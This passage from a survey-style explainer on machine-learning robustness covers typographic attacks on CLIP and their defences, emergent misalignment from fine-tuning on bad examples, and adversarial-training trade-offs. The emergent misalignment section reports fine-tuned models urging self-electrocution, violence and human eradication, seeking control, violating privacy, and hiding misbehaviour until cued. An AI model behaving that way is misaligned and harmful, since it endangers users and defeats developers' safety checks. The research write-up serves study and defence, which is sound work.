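Hufe and colleagues got even better results with a cruder defence, using a separate program to find and blur the text in each image before CLIP processed the image. For the same larger model, this raised accuracy on the photographs with wrong words to 79.6% and barely changed accuracy on unaltered photographs. It adds work for every image, but it leaves the network's ability to read intact for tasks that need it.

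Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tried to get a similar flexibility inside the network. They measured how strongly each text-reading head contributes to CLIP's summary of an image, and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this contribution on images without text. For a new image with contribution $\varphi$, they suppress the head only if

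$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold they choose for each model. The table gives their average results for five sizes of CLIP. RTA-100 and Disentangling are collections of images of objects with misleading handwritten notes.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
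| Liu and colleagues, heads always suppressed | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads suppressed above the threshold | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% |

Suppressing the heads only when they are unusually active kept most of the benefit and removed most of the harm to performance on ordinary photographs. In the largest model, that loss shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4. This supports the view that the trade-off here is contingent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that similar changes also improved several complete vision-language models' answers to questions about images with misleading text.

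None of these results guarantees safety against a determined attacker. A search might find text that keeps the heads below the threshold in Hufe and colleagues' defence. *Not What You Asked For* describes a similar search, in which a language model picks the words and positions most likely to mislead. Hufe and colleagues argue that nobody can optimise an attack against their defence because an attacker cannot follow a gradient through a choice of words, but this kind of search does not need a gradient.

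It is also unclear whether the defences preserve the generalisation that made CLIP useful. Both groups measured the loss of ordinary accuracy on photographs. If the altered models still recognise drawings and cartoons as well as before, CLIP can keep its broad concepts without the errors that written words cause. If recognition gets worse, the concepts and the errors share more of their cause than the findings on attention heads suggest.

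### Bad examples that change unrelated answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for human eradication. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or deceptive in ways its developers had trained it to avoid.

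Betley and colleagues also trained two sets of control models, one on secure code and one on the same insecure code but with the user requesting it for a computer security class. Both showed almost no misalignment on these questions. The models' answers to unrelated questions therefore depended on whether the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, not on the code alone.

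Emergent misalignment is a lack of robustness to small changes in the training data rather than in the input. It resembles data poisoning but does not need an attacker. A developer could cause it by accident with a badly checked dataset, and it would then affect every user of the model.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Even odd but harmless datasets can cause it, such as one in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, like enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos.

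### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice without changing its other answers, or it could become misaligned more broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability.

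A simplified linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents each prompt by two numbers. The first is 3 for every request for advice, and the second is 1 if the request is medical and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning adds a weight for each number, and the weighted sum determines how harmful the answer becomes. Fitting the bad medical examples requires a sum of 1 for the prompt $(3,1)$.

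The smallest weights that achieve this are $(0.3,\,0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.1. On a non-medical prompt, $(3,0)$, they give 0.9, so nearly all of the effect carries over. Weights that affect only medical prompts, $(0,1)$, have a squared length of 1, ten times as much. A training method that favours small weights will therefore learn the broad solution, even though both solutions fit the examples perfectly. This is the implicit bias described earlier, applied to changes in an already trained model.

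Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules to see whether any would lead to a narrower solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model had learned the financial examples at least as well as the other but behaved better on general questions. The differences shrank as they tested more answers, so they found no meaningfully better solution. In most of their experiments, models with lower training loss were more misaligned elsewhere. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and it didn't vary the training objective, so a different objective might still produce a narrower result.

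### Directions, personas and similar prompts

Some explanations attribute the spread to something general inside the model. Soligo and colleagues compared the activations of misaligned and ordinary answers and extracted a direction that could increase or reduce misalignment. Models trained on different bad advice had very similar directions. Other researchers found features that seem to represent a malicious persona, which the model learned from human text and which fine-tuning strengthens. If the model already has such a feature, strengthening it would be an easy way to fit bad examples of any kind.

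Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that ordinary generalisation explains the effect better. They say the lesson spreads most to prompts that the model already represents similarly to the training prompts. The same is true in the linear example. If the vectors for a new prompt $x$ and the training prompt $\mu$ have equal length, the smallest change that has an effect of 1 on $\mu$ has an effect on $x$ equal to the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

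To test this, they collected 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They measured each question's distance from the average training prompt, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned six models on four datasets, in 12 combinations, and had another language model score how harmful each answer was. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

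This is strong evidence that the spread is uneven and partly predictable. Individual questions will be harder to predict than the correlation suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over up to 20 neighbouring questions and reported the layer that worked best in each case, though many other layers gave similar results. The scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). For three of the four datasets, nearby questions were also more open-ended, which may make harmful answers easier to give. The relation still held for the fourth, insecure code, where nearby questions were not more open-ended.

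Zhang and colleagues found supporting evidence with a different method. The model's activations on a prompt before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. The behaviour of the pretrained model, before any safety training, was also somewhat predictive, with an average correlation of about 0.3 on the two larger question sets. Fine-tuning also shifted the internal representations of training and test prompts in similar directions.

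### Does one direction control every case?

Li and colleagues also tested the rival explanations directly. They measured the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
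| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions agreed only when the datasets had a similar conversational format. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset, although it comes from one model. Each model's own direction may still control its behaviour.

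Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, they argue, both should misbehave in the same pattern. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models, compared with only −0.08 in the instructed models. But the results varied widely between models, and for Olmo the two correlations were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66. Fine-tuning could also strengthen a persona that becomes active mainly on prompts similar to the training data, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

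Li and colleagues rewrote advice as short computer programs that return the same statements, and rewrote insecure code as requests for advice. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions, even though the content was the same. This is another case in which a seemingly minor change to the training data has a large effect on answers to unrelated questions.

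Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question also changed the average harmfulness of a resulting model's answers by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the tokens. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the earlier scores predicted these changes moderately well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but distance from the training data did not predict them. Ordinary generalisation, as measured by distance, therefore explains which subjects the learned behaviour extends to better than it explains why the wording matters so much.

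### What the matched controls add

Much of this research measures misalignment with a single score, using the original eight questions or a similarly small set. Domingues and colleagues built a larger benchmark, EMERGE, with 3,202 test items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data, such as requests for malware when a model was trained on insecure code. They also tracked coherence and general ability, because a model damaged by fine-tuning may give bad answers without having learned to be harmful.

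The study fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The control models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The effect therefore comes from the bad answers, not from the subject of the prompts or fine-tuning in general.

Zhang and colleagues got a less reassuring result with answers written by people. They trained some models on the most popular answers to questions from an online chemistry forum and others on the most unpopular. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, although the unpopular ones caused more. Even a popular forum answer may differ a lot from a carefully trained assistant's reply, so the models could have lost some of their earlier safety training. EMERGE's controls are closer to the original assistant's behaviour, so they would cause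 less of this forgetting.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can behave badly in very different ways. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. Several personas, or generalisation from different examples, might explain such differences more easily than a single evil persona would. They trained each combination only once, which is a weakness because the random seed alone can change what a model learns.

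### Limiting the spread

Since a narrow solution exists, a bad lesson does not have to spread broadly. But ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce the broad solution, which is useful when the lesson is good. For example, a model that learns to admit uncertainty on medical questions should also admit it on legal ones. If a developer penalises every change outside medicine, the penalty will stop good lessons from spreading as well as bad ones.

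A more selective remedy in the linear example is to add non-medical prompts with good answers. These require a sum of 0 for $(3,0)$, which leaves $(0,1)$ as the only solution. The model still learns to give bad medical advice but no longer gives bad answers elsewhere. But real models have far more ways to divide up prompts, so the added examples might prevent bad answers only in the subjects and formats they cover.

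Existing defences have had mixed results. Domingues and colleagues report that extra penalties during training reduce emergent misalignment but do not remove it. They also cite Dubiński and colleagues, who found that some interventions only hide the problem. The models pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. This is worse than an incomplete defence because developers may believe the model is safe.

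CLIP is easier to defend because text in an image is visible, a separate program can find it, and the heads that process it do relatively little else. A developer who fine-tunes a language model may not know which examples are bad or which of their properties the model will generalise. Checking the training data is therefore the safest way to limit the spread, since removing bad examples does not restrict what the model learns from good ones. Li and colleagues' distance measure could help developers find problems the checks miss, by showing which questions the model represents most like the new data so that they can test those. Developers would also need to vary the wording of the questions, because distance did not predict the effect of adding a few tokens.

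## What training against one disturbance costs under others

Making a system resist one kind of disturbance can leave it weaker against another. Adversarial training makes a network resist small changes to pixels, but the network may then cope less well with other attacks, or with backgrounds and styles absent from its training data. Researchers had already found the same problem in designed systems such as power grids and computer networks.

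### A forest planted for the expected sparks

Highly optimised tolerance is the theory that optimising a system for the disturbances its designers expect makes it efficient but also fragile. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, illustrated it with a forest on a square grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on a random cell. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is

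$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of cells with trees and $\langle f\rangle$ is the share that burns, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

If a forester plants trees at random on a grid, the yield rises until about 59% of the cells hold trees. Above this density, one connected cluster spreads across the grid, so a single spark can burn most of the forest, and the yield falls towards zero.

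A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle's algorithm started with an empty 32-by-32 grid and repeatedly added a tree wherever it would raise the expected yield most. This produced compact patches of forest separated by firebreaks, with yields above 0.9. The patches were small where sparks were likely and large where they were rare.

The fragility comes from concentrating protection where sparks are most common, as a simpler forest shows. Suppose the forester has ten firebreaks to place across a long strip of trees, and 99% of sparks land in the left half. The best plan cuts the left half into ten patches, each 5% of the forest, and leaves the right half whole. If a spark burns the whole patch it lands in, the expected loss is $0.99\times5\%+0.01\times50\%\approx5.5\%$. If the sparks later fall evenly along the strip, the expected loss rises to 27.5%.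 Spacing the same ten firebreaks evenly would create eleven equal patches, with an expected loss of 9.1% in both cases.

Faults in the firebreaks can also increase the expected loss, even when the sparks follow the distribution the design assumed. If a tree grows in the firebreak between the two halves, a spark in the patch next to it can burn 55% of the forest, and the expected loss nearly doubles, to over 10%.

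Carlson and Doyle describe two weaknesses in their optimised forests. When sparks fell evenly on a forest designed for an uneven pattern, large fires became more common than small ones, and one missing cell in a firebreak let fire spread to the next patch. They do not say how much yield was lost. Forests with randomly placed trees have neither weakness, because they have no design that a change could disrupt.

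Carlson and Doyle offered their theory as an alternative to the idea that complex systems settle at the edge of chaos. In their model, optimised forests do best at a density far above the critical density, which is where randomly arranged forests do best. They say the model does not realistically represent any specific system, but they see the same mixture of robustness and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living things.

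Ordinary training resembles the forester's method because it minimises the average loss over the inputs developers expect. But the forester's plan is fragile because firebreaks are scarce, and the theory doesn't identify an equivalent scarce resource in a neural network.

### Giving up some yield to avoid ruin

Even if the sparks and firebreaks never change, maximising the average yield can be a poor goal, because it accepts occasional fires that destroy much of the forest. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, therefore gave the forester a different goal. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the value of the outcome is

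$$u(s)=\frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, maximising the average of $u$ is the same as minimising the average loss. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to large fires. Losing half the forest is five times as bad as losing a tenth of it when $\alpha=1$, and about 19 times as bad when $\alpha=-3$.

Avoiding the worst fires reduced the average yield only slightly. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, it fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with $\alpha=-3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha=-5$. Very large fires became much rarer, and the chance of losing the whole forest fell to zero. Newman and colleagues note that the yield could fall more in other models.

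They also conjectured that the new design would suffer less from changed sparks and broken firebreaks, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. The strip of forest behaves as they expected:

| Patches | Expected loss, sparks as planned | Expected loss, sparks fall evenly | Largest possible fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on the left, 1 on the right | 5.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
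| 8 on the left, 3 on the right | 6.4% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| 11 equal patches | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Moving two firebreaks to the right half lowers average yield by 0.9 percentage points under the planned sparks, but reduces the loss by 16 points if the sparks change. Most of the fragility therefore comes from pursuing the last small gain in average yield. Adversarial training also gives up some average performance to avoid bad outcomes, but it covers only the disturbances that developers include in training.

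### A fixed total in feedback systems

A stricter trade-off holds for linear feedback systems, such as a simple cruise control that adjusts the engine to keep a car's speed constant. Let $|S(\omega)|$ be the factor by which the feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance with frequency $\omega$. A factor below 1 means that the feedback damps the disturbance, and a factor above 1 means that it amplifies it. In the 1940s, the engineer Hendrik Bode showed that

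$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

if the system is stable with and without the feedback and its response to fast changes dies away quickly enough. Damping at some frequencies must therefore come with amplification at others.

Suppose the feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide. This contributes $\ln 0.1\approx-2.3$ to the integral. If the offsetting amplification is spread evenly over a band five units wide, the logarithm there has to be 0.46, so the feedback makes disturbances in that band about 1.6 times as large. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive and the amplification has to be greater still.

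Nobody has proved a similar conservation law for classifiers, and no such law could hold for all data. Yang and colleagues' argument about well-separated classes extends to several kinds of disturbance at once, so two kinds of robustness can conflict only when disturbing images from different classes can produce the same image.

### Resisting two attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such an overlap occurs in the data distribution introduced by Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust, but one that sums the weak features is not.

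Under $\ell_1$ attacks, which limit the total change across all features, the strong feature is instead the vulnerable one. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. The weak features of a +1 example average 0.03 each, so their sum is about 300, and the same budget can change it by at most 2.

Combining the features doesn't help. If the $\ell_\infty$ attacker reverses the weak features of +1 examples and the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature of −1 examples, both groups end up with the same distribution, in which the strong feature is probably +1 and the weak features average −0.03. A classifier that labels 80% of these inputs +1 is wrong on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The two error rates always add up to 100%, and the same holds with the labels swapped. The average error under the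 two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and small movements of the image. They arranged the features on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions. The average error is then at least 50% minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. A classifier that looks for the strong feature in one place may miss it, while one that ignores all $N$ positions must rely on weak features that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reverse.

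The conflict was much milder on real photographs. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 4/255, $\ell_1$ attacks with a total change of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), and small rotations and shifts. The table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the more damaging of two attacks for each image.

| Training | Attacker chooses $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ | Attacker chooses $\ell_\infty$ or movement |
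|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Against the other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Against both | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the attacks did not conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of the two scores from networks that each faced only one attack. Networks trained against both attacks scored about five points below this ideal. Training against $\ell_1$ attacks alone gave 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave little protection against $\ell_1$ attacks.

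The networks trained against both attacks classified every training image correctly, so their remaining errors came from failing to generalise to new images. This suggests that the conflict on CIFAR-10 depends at least partly on the amount of data or the training method.

On handwritten digits, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together had only 52% accuracy, partly because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks used in training made it seem more robust than it was. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works well against small changes to every pixel. Changes below the threshold did not affect the output, so the gradient there was zero. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ training attacks follow the gradient, which gave them no information about which pixels to change. Attacks that did not use gradients often succeeded by pushing a few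 pixels past the threshold.

A model that resists each of two attacks may still be vulnerable if an attacker combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a smaller movement with smaller pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Researchers were still working on this conflict in 2025. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues extended their method of averaging separately trained copies of a network to this problem. They trained one copy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and another against $\ell_2$ attacks, and reported that the averaged network balanced the two kinds of robustness better than earlier methods did.

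### How an attack makes a spurious feature useful

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can also make a network rely more on spurious features, such as backgrounds, even when nobody attacks it.

They studied a linear model that predicts a number $y$ as $w\cdot x$ and pays the squared error. An attacker with an $\ell_p$ budget of $\epsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and will always move it away from the true value. The adversarial loss is therefore

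$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\epsilon\|w\|_q\big)^2\big].$$

For an $\ell_1$ attack, $\|w\|_q$ is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does most damage by putting the whole perturbation on one feature. For an $\ell_2$ attack it is the length of the weight vector, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label in the training data. Any weights on them that add up to 1 then predict the label perfectly. The table shows how far an attack of size 1 can move the prediction.

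| Weights (core, spurious) | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

Using both features reduces the damage from $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks because the attacker has to divide a limited perturbation budget between the features. It gives no protection against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which can change every feature by the full amount at once.

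The result for $\ell_\infty$ attacks changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If that feature equals three times the label, the weights (0, 1/3) also fit perfectly, and an attack of size 1 moves the prediction by only 1/3, so the model does best by relying on the spurious feature alone.

This reliance causes errors when the correlation changes. If the spurious feature has the opposite sign in a new setting, the weights (0.5, 0.5) predict zero for every input, while (1, 0) is still always right.

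Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero would also choose (0.5, 0.5), the shortest weight vector that fits the data, so this example does not show that adversarial training makes matters worse. The two methods differ when the spurious feature only roughly matches the core feature. In Moayeri and colleagues' model, the label depends on the core features plus some noise, so ordinary regression with enough data gives the spurious features no weight.

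Under an $\ell_2$ attack, shifting a small share $a$ of the weight to a spurious feature raises the ordinary squared error in proportion to $a^2$, but reduces the attacker's effect in proportion to $a$. If $a$ is 0.01, $a^2$ is 0.0001, so a small enough shift always lowers the total error under attack.

In simulations with two core features and three spurious ones, the model relied more on the spurious features as $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks grew larger. Under strong $\ell_1$ attacks, it spread its weights almost evenly over all five features. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it used the spurious features only when their scale was larger.

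The theory covers only linear models with unlimited data, and it assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. That assumption is reasonable for a bird in front of a background, but not for a misleading colour on the bird itself.

### Backgrounds in real networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 adversarially trained networks. These were ResNets of two sizes, with five strengths of $\ell_2$ training and five of $\ell_\infty$ training for each size. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

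One test used pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In half of the test, the background came from another picture of the same class, and in the other half it came from a random picture. The difference in accuracy between the halves measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks relied on it more than the ordinary network of the same size, compared with five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the random backgrounds, the larger ordinary ResNet lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the same design with the strongest $\ell_2$ training lost 18.9%.

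Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, gave similar results. The researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained a new last layer on a set of pictures, 95% of which had a background that matched the bird. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger gap in accuracy between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

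Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a drop on unusual photographs could reflect a network that is worse overall. To account for this, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on unusual images by its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. This ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took of household objects at home from unusual angles. The ratio stayed roughly constant on images with noise, blur and digital distortions.

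The paper concludes that adversarial training harms OOD generalisation specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations. The ObjectNet comparison supports this, but ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background, so those changes may also contribute to the harm. The tests with pasted backgrounds are stronger evidence because only the background changes.

The results for $\ell_\infty$ training were mixed, as one would expect if the effect depends on the scale of the spurious features. In a test with ten broad classes, $\ell_\infty$ training made the networks less sensitive to the object relative to its background, but it had no such effect in a test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, backgrounds differ less from one class to the next, so a small perturbation is enough to make a background misleading. In some wider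 networks, $\ell_\infty$ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds, which their theory does not explain.

They also showed that a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images of five classes red and most images of the other five green, then trained networks on them without attacks. When the test images had the same tints, a stronger link between tint and class raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised clean accuracy. The tint raised every value in one colour channel by 0.25, a change too large for a small perturbation to hide.

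The tint improved robustness to attacks but would mislead the network on images with the opposite tints, so a feature can be spurious without being fragile. Reliance on spurious features therefore cannot, in general, be the common cause of brittleness and poor OOD generalisation.

### When the attack weakens the spurious feature

Adversarial training can also reduce reliance on a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens in a linear classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb every training example once, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature was no longer correlated with the label.

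With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the second classifier often did better when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, it did better only if the core feature separated the two classes more clearly than the spurious one did. The $\ell_2$ perturbations did not consistently improve the classifier. Both kinds of perturbation could make it worse when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly.

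A rough calculation shows that a perturbation removes a larger share of a feature's average product with the label when the two are weakly correlated. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, so that their product averages 1. A spurious feature of the same size that matches the label in 70% of examples has an average product of $0.7-0.3=0.4$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.3, which is a loss of a tenth for the core feature and a quarter for the spurious one. The table gives the ratio of the spurious average to the core average for other cases.

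| Examples in which the spurious feature matches | Size of the spurious feature | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 95% | 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation favours whichever feature has the larger average, which fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that $\ell_\infty$ training increases reliance on a spurious feature only when that feature has the larger scale. An $\ell_2$ perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it removes a more equal share of each and does less to weaken the spurious one.

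Wang and colleagues confirmed their predictions with simulated data, and found the same pattern when they perturbed the data afresh at every training step. But they used only linear classifiers and, in the main calculations, a very small perturbation of 0.01. They also point out that it is hard to measure how separable the features of real images are. A developer therefore cannot easily tell in advance whether a particular dataset will show an improvement or a loss.

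### Features that transfer better

The most positive evidence comes from transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one task to another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary and robust networks on ImageNet and adapted them to 12 other image collections. They did this in two ways, first by training only a new last layer on the new images, and then by training the whole network further.

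| Collection | New last layer, ordinary | New last layer, robust | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of all 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

The robust networks transferred better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. One robust network with 56.8% accuracy on ImageNet reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10 after further training of the whole network, almost the same as an ordinary network with 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Among equally robust networks, however, those that were more accurate on ImageNet transferred better.

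The advantage was much smaller when the researchers retrained the whole network, probably because further training can replace features that suit the new task poorly. They also chose the best strength of adversarial training for each collection and confirmed the results with new random seeds. A developer would still have to find a suitable strength for each task.

Strong adversarial training worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $\ell_2$ attacks of size 3 and 1, while attacks about a tenth as strong worked best for the other collections. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution caused the difference. CIFAR images have only 32 by 32 pixels, so enlarging them for an ImageNet network turns each pixel into a block and leaves no fine detail. When they shrank the images in all 12 collections to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, strong adversarial training worked best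 for the other collections too.

This suggests that ordinary networks rely on fine patterns that disappear in enlarged images, and that adversarial training helps by shifting them to coarser features. Adversarial training can hurt when the task depends on fine detail, such as small differences between aircraft. If the permitted perturbation is larger than the difference between two classes, the network learns to ignore the feature that separates them.

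Transfer learning is only indirect evidence about OOD generalisation, because the network gets labelled examples from the new dataset. A more direct test used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the styles of different paintings, changing their textures but keeping their shapes. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks classified these images better than ordinary networks did, without further training.

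Moayeri and colleagues tested networks that Salman and colleagues had released, so the same collection of networks both transferred better to new tasks and relied more on backgrounds. These findings are compatible because a new last layer can learn to ignore the background when it doesn't help classify the new training images. In the Waterbirds test, 95% of the new training images had matching backgrounds, so training did little to discourage the last layer from using them.

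### Which shifts adversarial training helps with

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on patterns that the chosen attack can change and more on patterns that it cannot. This improves OOD accuracy when the latter stay reliable in the new setting, as when repainting a photograph changes its fine textures but keeps the larger shapes. It lowers OOD accuracy when the new setting breaks the correlation between the label and something large that the attack cannot easily change, such as the background. The drop is largest after strong $\ell_2$ training on data with strong spurious correlations, while $\ell_\infty$ training can raise or lower OOD accuracy.

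Moayeri and colleagues found no benefit on ordinary image corruptions beyond what clean accuracy predicts. They tested noise, blur and digital distortions, but not weather effects such as fog. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier work in which different classifiers did best on different corruptions. A good result on one corruption is therefore weak evidence about the others.

The loss from spurious features seems to depend on the training data. In the two-feature example, a model gains nothing by splitting its weight if the second feature is unrelated to the label, because that feature then only adds errors. Adversarial training on photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds should therefore not increase reliance on the background. Neither Moayeri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this on real images. Their results also come from networks trained on ImageNet or on simulated data, so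 they may not apply to adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, which starts from features learned on far more varied images.

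## Broad pretraining and what fine-tuning does to it

Developers usually start from a network pretrained on large and varied data, then fine-tune it on their own examples. Varied pretraining can greatly improve OOD accuracy, but fine-tuning can remove part of the gain. To measure either effect, researchers first need to know what OOD accuracy to expect from an ordinary network.

### Accuracy on a line

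In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on test data from the training distribution (in-distribution, or ID, accuracy) with their accuracy on shifted data. For many shifts, the two rose together closely. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a straight line through the rescaled accuracies explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set built in nearly the same way as the original. For satellite images from later years, a similar line explained 98.4%. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it, and even simple nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as deep networks.

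The rescaling is the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. If the fitted line has slope $m$ and intercept $c$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\big(m\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))+c\big).$$

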